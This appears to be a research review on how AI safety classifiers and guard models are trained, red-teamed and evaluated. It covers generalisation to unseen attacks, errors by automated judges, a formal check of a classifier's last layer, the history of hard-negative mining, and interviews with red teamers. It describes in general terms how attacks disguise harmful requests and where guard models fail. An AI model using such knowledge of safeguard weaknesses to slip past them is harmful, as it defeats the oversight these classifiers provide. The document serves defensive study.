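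The worst result matters more than the average, because attackers can choose their method. A classifier with 95% recall on four attack families and 20% on a fifth averages 80%, but an attacker who finds the fifth will usually succeed. Anthropic's main test of its Constitutional Classifiers also used techniques absent from training, but it did not measure how much performance fell when each family was left out of training.

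Outsiders often do not know what a released guard model was trained on, so they may write new prompts to test it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, was right on 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones. For Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, the gap between public and new prompts was 6.5 points.

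Young suggests that the models may have been trained on the public prompts. That is plausible, but the two sets differ in other ways. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones (7%), so a model that allowed everything would score 31 points higher on the public set without having memorised anything. The new prompts also often disguised requests with professional settings, such as business or research, so they may have been harder. Isolating memorisation would require new prompts with the same mix of tactics and labels as the public ones.

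Young recommends judging guard models mainly by how well they generalise. The accuracy gap alone can't measure this, because a model that is right 30% of the time on both sets has no gap. The low accuracy on new prompts is more worrying than the gap. Young also found that two guard models sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it, an error that a test of ordinary classifiers would not reveal.

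An input's format can cause failures as large as those from unfamiliar attacks. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on records of AI agents using tools and on inputs that include a written policy to enforce. The table gives the models' F1 scores.

| Guard model | Agent records (ATBench) | Policy violations (PolicyGuardBench) | User-defined policies (DynaBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
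| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 9.8% | 4.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 7.3% | 59.5% | 13.2% |
| AgentDoG, built for agent records | 71.1% | 60.6% | 65.9% |
| PolicyGuard, built for policy violations | 7.1% | 87.6% | 72.0% |
| UniGuard, 0.6B | 66.4% | 64.8% | 74.9% |

The small Qwen3Guard model scores 85.2% on WildGuard's test of ordinary requests but only 9.8% on agent records. PolicyGuard has the best score on the task it was built for and the worst on agent records. F1 scores in the sixties are harder to interpret, because a model that flags everything gets 66.7% if half of the test set is unsafe.

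Pham and colleagues made UniGuard by retraining that Qwen3Guard model. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite each one as a conversation, an agent record and a record of several agents working together. Unlike counterfactual pairs, the versions of a case share a label and differ in format. An extra loss then pulls the network's representations of the same case together. For version $i$ of a case, with representation $z_i$, it is

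$$-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log\frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a}\exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

where $P(i)$ contains the other versions of the same case, $a$ runs over all the other examples in the comparison, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes similar representations from dissimilar ones. A second extra loss penalises the model for being more confident than its results across formats justify.

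Average F1 over the three tests rose from 23.6% to 68.7%. Training on the rewritten cases without either extra loss reached 55.7%, so about 70% of the gain came from the data alone. Results on ordinary requests and answers barely changed. On agent records, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 49 points to 8.

UniGuard's training data included agent records, although not in the benchmark's format. The test therefore shows that the model can handle new variants of a format it knows, which is easier than handling an entirely new one. Pham and colleagues also make no claim about new kinds of harm.

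### When the judge's errors become labels

Hong and colleagues also attacked Llama 2, which its developers had trained extensively to avoid toxic replies, and reported 196 successful attacks. But most of the replies they print are clumsy statements that a harmless question makes no sense. In one, Llama 2 denies that a dog can be in a dog's litter, and the judge gives this a 67% chance of being toxic. The generator seems to have found errors in the judge as well as, or instead of, weaknesses in Llama 2.

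Sixteen people each spent five minutes attacking Llama 2 and found nothing that scored above 0.5. Hong and colleagues took this as evidence of the generator's strength, but people asked to provoke toxic replies are unlikely to ask about dogs.

Hong and colleagues compared the verdicts of the judge used in their other experiments with GPT-4's. They report a precision of 71%, although their breakdown of the verdicts implies that GPT-4 agreed with only 53% of the judge's toxic labels. The judge's scores also correlated strongly with those of two other toxicity classifiers. This makes overfitting to one judge less likely, but similar classifiers can make the same errors.

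*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gave eight judges from earlier red-teaming research the same replies from two Llama models under attack. For one kind of attack, the first author also labelled all 1,040 replies and counted 48 as successes. The judges all agreed in rejecting 918 of these replies and accepting 10. They disagreed on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 successes.

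The table compares four of the judges with the human labels. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Judge | Successes missed, out of 48 | Failures counted as successes | Share of its "successes" that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 40% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 31% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 18% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 35 | 45 | 78% |

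If a developer used the replies to apparently successful attacks as harmful training examples, the last column would be the share of wrong labels. That share rises as the target becomes safer and fewer attacks succeed. With Llama Guard 3's error rates, about 2% of the apparent successes would be wrong if half of all attacks worked, and about 68% if only 1% worked. Bad labels come to dominate a good classifier's apparent mistakes for the same reason.

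The judges' errors are also systematic, so a classifier can learn them. For one of the Llama models, the moderation service counted 34 failures as successes, and 32 of these contained typical refusal phrases. Most were refusals of requests about weapons, and the mention of weapons had evidently triggered the service. A classifier trained on such labels could learn to block refusals. The service also has no category for misinformation, which accounts for 23 of the 35 successes it missed, so a classifier trained on its labels could learn to allow misinformation.

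Some disagreements come from the threshold used to turn a judge's scores into successes. One judge rated replies from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%. The choice of judge could also reverse a comparison between models. Llama 3 was more vulnerable than Llama 2 according to the moderation service but less vulnerable according to the HarmBench classifier, and the human labels showed little difference.

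One person judged the human labels, and another might draw the line elsewhere. Wan and colleagues counted fake news as harmful only if it had a plausible harmful consequence, but they counted weapons instructions as harmful even if the instructions would not work. Researchers often leave such choices unstated. Of the 76 red-teaming papers Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own.

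Of the judges, GPT-4o with written criteria and a yes-or-no answer agreed best with the human labels, at a kappa of 0.81. A developer could also run several judges and have people read only the replies on which they disagree. In this experiment, people would have read 11% of the replies, which included 81% of the successes. They would still miss errors that all the judges made, so a small random sample of the other replies would be worth checking too.

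### A formal check of the last layer

Attacks can reveal that a classifier has weaknesses but can never prove that it has none. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to prove that a classifier flags every point in a region, without searching for attacks. They worked with the classifier's last layer, which turns a list of numbers $x$ representing the whole text into a score $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$. If each number $x_i$ lies between a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$, the region is a box, and the lowest score anywhere in it is $\sigma(z_{\min})$, with

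$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\ w_i u_i) + b$$

If the lowest score in the box is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. For example, let $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0$, with $x_1$ between 1 and 2 and $x_2$ between 0 and 1. Then $z_{\min} = 2 - 1 = 1$, and the lowest score is 0.73, which is above a threshold of 0.5. If $x_2$ can be as high as 3, $z_{\min}$ falls to -1 and the lowest score to 0.27, so the classifier no longer flags every point.

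Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers and drew boxes around each classifier's representations of 10,000 harmful statements from *ToxiGen*. Every arrangement of boxes failed for every classifier. Simply running the classifiers on the statements would have revealed the same weakness, because some of the statements used to draw the boxes scored as low as 0.002, and any box that contains such a statement must fail.

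They also modelled the harmful representations as a mixture of bell-shaped distributions and calculated what share of the mixture lay above the classifier's threshold. The share was 90% for a classifier based on GPT-2, 80% for one based on Llama 3.1 8B and 55% for one based on BERT. Lowering the BERT classifier's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its share to 100%, but reduced its precision from 93% to 63% on a test set in which half the examples were harmful.

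The calculation needs no attacks, but the regions still depend on sampled examples, which a language model wrote in this case. A single box around the Llama classifier's representations contained only 23% of new harmful statements from the same collection. A box may also contain points that no text produces, and Kezins and colleagues cannot turn a failing point back into text. The calculation also leaves out the earlier layers, which determine where a text's representation falls, so even if a box passed, a disguised request could still get through if those layers placed it outside the box.

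## How the method passed between research communities

In 1994, Sung and Poggio retrained a face detector on its false alarms. About thirty years later, Anthropic's researchers looked for harmless topics that their classifier blocked too often and retrained it on those. Safety researchers may have taken the method from computer vision, or they may have developed it independently in response to a similar problem. Their terminology and citations offer some evidence of which happened, but it is weaker than it first appears.

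### Two names and a disputed origin

Sung and Poggio called their loop a "boot-strap" strategy. By 2016 people often called it hard negative mining, according to Shrivastava and colleagues, who connect the name with Felzenszwalb and colleagues' algorithm for support vector machines. Shrivastava and colleagues preferred "hard example mining" for their own version because it selects examples from every class of object, not just from the background.

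The older name, "bootstrapping", now has other uses. In *HaloGuard 1.0*, "bootstrap" refers to generating instructions with a language model, filtering them and fine-tuning on those that remain. Sharma and colleagues use the word in its statistical sense, to mean estimating uncertainty by resampling data. A search for "bootstrapping" in safety papers can therefore turn up matches unrelated to hard-negative mining.

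Vision researchers give different accounts of who started hard-negative mining. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples*, credit Sung and Poggio. Shrivastava and colleagues also credit them, but add "if not earlier". Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Object Detection with Deformable Part Models*, trace the method "at least" to two later detectors, one by Schneiderman and Kanade and one by Viola and Jones.

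These accounts conflict less than they seem to, and both probably lead back to Sung and Poggio's work. The words "at least" allow for an earlier origin, and Ross Girshick, who co-wrote both the 2013 article and Shrivastava and colleagues' paper, may have learned of the older work between the two. Kanade had helped build the 1996 Carnegie Mellon face detector, which used an adapted version of Sung and Poggio's loop.

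The two papers that credit Sung and Poggio are not independent evidence either. Wan, Chen and colleagues cite Shrivastava and colleagues and describe the loop in very similar words. Their reference to Sung and Poggio also combines the title of Sung's 1996 thesis with the date 1994 and both authors' names. Researchers sometimes copy citations from other papers, so even a correct credit is weak evidence of where they learned a method.

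### From finding hard examples to making them

The link between mining and adversarial training is easier to trace. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* for subtly altered images that fool a network. They described their approach as "close in spirit" to hard-negative mining and cited the 2008 detector by Felzenszwalb and two colleagues. Much as in hard-negative mining, they kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed it into the training data.

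However, their definition of a hard negative had already changed from Sung and Poggio's. They describe it as an example that the model gives a low probability but should give a high one. Taken literally, this definition describes an object the detector missed, whereas Sung and Poggio had collected false alarms.

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used the term "adversarial training" and introduced a faster way to make adversarial examples. Goodfellow and Szegedy had worked on the 2013 paper, so they knew of the connection to hard-negative mining, even if later users of the term did not.

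Other researchers have distinguished mining hard examples from constructing them. *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (2016) lists mining among the oldest related work, but points out that mined examples occur naturally. It also reports that only about 2.2% of a million digits altered by small random-looking shifts and distortions fooled the networks, which is a reason to construct examples instead of looking for them. The survey *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks* (2022) adds that mined negatives make training harder but are not the worst case, because mining does not search for the change that raises the loss most.

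### What safety researchers cite

The table compares the names that four groups use with the earlier work they credit.

| Work | Name for the method | Earlier work credited |
|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | Adversarial examples | The 2008 detector by Felzenszwalb and two colleagues |
| Sharma and colleagues | Automated red teaming | Perez and colleagues; also Markov and colleagues, for active learning and synthetic data |
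| *HaloGuard 1.0* | Paired counterfactuals, hard negatives | Two 2020 papers on language processing, by Kaushik and others and by Gardner and others |
| Gupta and colleagues | Hard-example mining | Shrivastava and colleagues |

Gupta and colleagues come closest to saying that they inherited the method, writing that they adapt online hard example mining to safety training. But they say that a different technique motivated their design: consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to a disguised question as it would to the plain one.

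HaloGuard's developers use the vision researchers' term "hard negatives" but do not mention object detectors in their review of earlier work. They credit Kaushik's edited documents and Gardner's "contrast sets", which are test examples with small changes that reverse the correct label.

Sharma and colleagues list 50 references, none of them about hard-negative mining. Only two, a book on human error and a paper on confidence intervals, date from before 2016. They draw on the work of Perez and colleagues, and Ethan Perez was also part of their own team, supervising the first stages of the Constitutional Classifiers project.

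Perez and colleagues have clear ties to adversarial data collection. They trained their judge on conversations in which crowdworkers had attacked chatbots. They also thank Douwe Kiela, who worked with Kaushik on the comparison between adversarial and ordinary questions. The acknowledgment shows that the two groups were in contact, though not what Kiela contributed.

The missing citations prove little. Engineers may know the vision research well but not mention it, since researchers often leave out the origin of a method that seems like common knowledge. Sharma and colleagues also say they omitted some details to keep their system secure.

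Similar methods can also have different names. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) describes training a small classifier, computing its loss on every training example, and discarding the fifth with the highest loss as likely outliers. Of the rest, only examples with above-average loss are kept, which the paper calls "hard but learnable". The procedure closely resembles Schroff and colleagues' choice of semi-hard negatives, but a search for "mining" might not find it.

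The older name, "hard-negative mining", probably reached language processing through text retrieval. *Beyond Recall Saturation* (2026), a paper on searching legal documents, still uses it for collecting highly ranked passages that nobody has marked as relevant. The paper reports that training on the hardest negatives alone was unstable, so it mixes in medium and easy ones.

The evidence suggests that the method passed between communities by several routes. Adversarial training began with researchers who knew about mining, and Gupta and colleagues borrowed directly from vision. Automated red teaming owes more to adversarial data collection. OpenAI's moderation loop could plausibly have been discovered independently, because anyone with a working classifier has good reason to send its likely errors to annotators when harmful examples are rare and labels are expensive. But Markov and colleagues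 call their loop active learning, and Sung used active learning to explain his own loop in 1996, so both loops may derive from earlier work on active learning.

### Red teaming before it produced training data

Red teaming has a separate history. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces it to American military simulations in the 1960s, which tried to anticipate Soviet threats. The red team played the enemy to expose weaknesses in a plan. According to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), computer-security specialists later adopted the practice and simulated break-ins to find flaws. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), a study of people who attack language models, cites both traditions, listing research on military decisions alongside Perez and colleagues.

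AI companies adopted some of computer security's institutions as well as its terminology. Anthropic ran its tests through HackerOne, a company that organises bug bounties. For the 2025 prototype, Anthropic received 800 applications and paid out $95,000. Cunningham and colleagues used HackerOne again, and government institutes in Britain and the United States also attacked versions of their system.

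A conventional red team delivers a report and succeeds if it finds one serious vulnerability. The engineers who fix the vulnerability do not need many variations on it, but a training set needs many varied attacks with correct labels. It also needs harmless requests that resemble the attacks, which a red team has no reason to write. Omitting a kind of attack from a report leaves a weakness undiscovered, but when a training set omits it, the classifier may also learn that such requests are safe.

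In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues tried to train harmful behaviour out of a model using successful attacks as training data. The improvement did not carry over reliably to other settings, for example from ordinary text to code. This was one reason they turned to separate classifiers.

Red teaming's military and security background also affects which harms people look for. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that red teamers still tend to imagine a hostile person trying to break the system. Red teamers may then overlook harm in ordinary use, such as stereotypes or poor treatment of people who speak a dialect.

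### Twenty-two people who make attack data

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people for 40 to 60 minutes each to learn how they build collections of attacks. To recruit them, the researchers searched two public platforms for red-teaming datasets and papers, identified 107 suitable people, and invited 76, starting with those whose work had the most downloads or citations. Twelve participants had created their own datasets and ten had reused existing ones. Two of the researchers analysed the transcripts by theme.

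All 22 participants had a background in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part. The findings therefore describe academic research better than the work of companies that run large safety classifiers.

Twenty of the 22 participants treated red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. They cared about how often attacks succeeded and how much of the space those attacks covered. The other two treated it as detecting inappropriate content, with fixed labels and scores such as F1. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute this difference to training in reinforcement learning or in language processing, but their figures fit that explanation poorly, because at least twelve of the fourteen participants who described themselves as experts in language models or language processing used the search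 approach.

Definitions of harm often passed from one dataset to the next without much scrutiny. Participants who reused a dataset usually kept its categories, and those who filtered data with a tool such as Llama Guard adopted its definition of harm. One participant used mostly requests about illegal activity because they considered fake news about celebrities less serious. Another objected to an inherited definition and removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because of their labels. If nobody objects, a category missing from an early dataset may also be missing from classifiers trained years later.

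Nineteen participants studied only single requests, not longer conversations. None had worked with experts outside computer science on red teaming, although one said that only professionals can judge whether some dangerous technical answers are accurate. Another participant's laboratory lost access to OpenAI's models because producing harmful text for its research broke the terms of use.

### How instructions change what red teamers find

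A red team's results also depend on what its organisers ask for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated. The instructions differed in 13 ways, including length, the range of harms covered and whether they defined harm. They ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words.

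They then tested the effect of such differences. They took five real instructions, including those Anthropic and Meta had given to human attackers, and had a language model rewrite each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. The same attack model followed each of the 45 versions to produce 100 attacks. The researchers refined these attacks with PAIR and tried them on five chat models. A separate model judged the 20,812 usable results. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

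| Kind of harm | Broad kind only | Narrower type of harm | One specific harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

More detailed instructions made attacks less successful for autonomy and physical harms. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe physical harm makes well-guarded models more likely to refuse, and that a narrow target leaves the attacker with fewer options. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best. Developers therefore can't assume that either broad or narrow instructions will always expose more failures.

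Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1%) than when they did not (18.7%). These comparisons are less reliable than those in the table because the researchers did not add or remove the examples and definitions. Both came with the five original texts, which also differed in many other ways.

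The kind of harm the organisers requested affected the odds of success nearly as much as the chat model they tested. In the statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm altered those odds by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target. The main patterns also appeared when Feffer and colleagues used a stronger proprietary model as the attacker or the target.

The simulations involved no people, although all five original instructions were written for people, who may respond to them differently. Feffer and colleagues also did not train a classifier on the attacks, so instructions that produced more successes might not produce better training data. Still, their results suggest caution when a red team finds few failures of some kind. The model may resist such attacks well, or the instructions may have been poor at eliciting those failures. In either case, a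 training set built only from successful attacks will contain few examples of that harm.

### Who gains from shared and withheld data

Vision researchers usually compare their systems on public data. Wan, Chen and colleagues at the electronics company Xiaomi tested their detector on FDDB, a collection of 5,171 faces in 2,845 photographs. FDDB came with scoring software and a public list of results, so they could compare their detector with many others without rebuilding them. Public benchmarks like this help small teams and newcomers most, because they can show that a method works even if they have no access to a large company's data.

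A public collection of attacks can help attackers as well as researchers, and it becomes less useful as a test once developers train on it. Ganguli and colleagues released theirs anyway, hoping the field would develop shared standards. Feffer and colleagues keep their raw attacks private but offer them on request to researchers and the safety teams of affected developers. They also recommend that organisers who cannot publish their instructions describe them using the 13 dimensions from the review.

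Keeping attacks private protects the public if attackers would otherwise learn something useful from them. It also spares companies unfavourable comparisons, and much of the disadvantage falls on outside researchers. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to test their closed models, received no reply and left those models out.

Harmless requests that a classifier wrongly blocks are less risky to share. A company could publish some of them after removing personal details, and outsiders could use them to measure and reduce false positives. Attackers might still learn something about what the classifier does and doesn't block, so the company would need to leave out the most sensitive subjects. XSTest and OR-Bench are public collections of similar requests, but researchers or language models wrote them. Requests from real users would show which mistakes people encounter.
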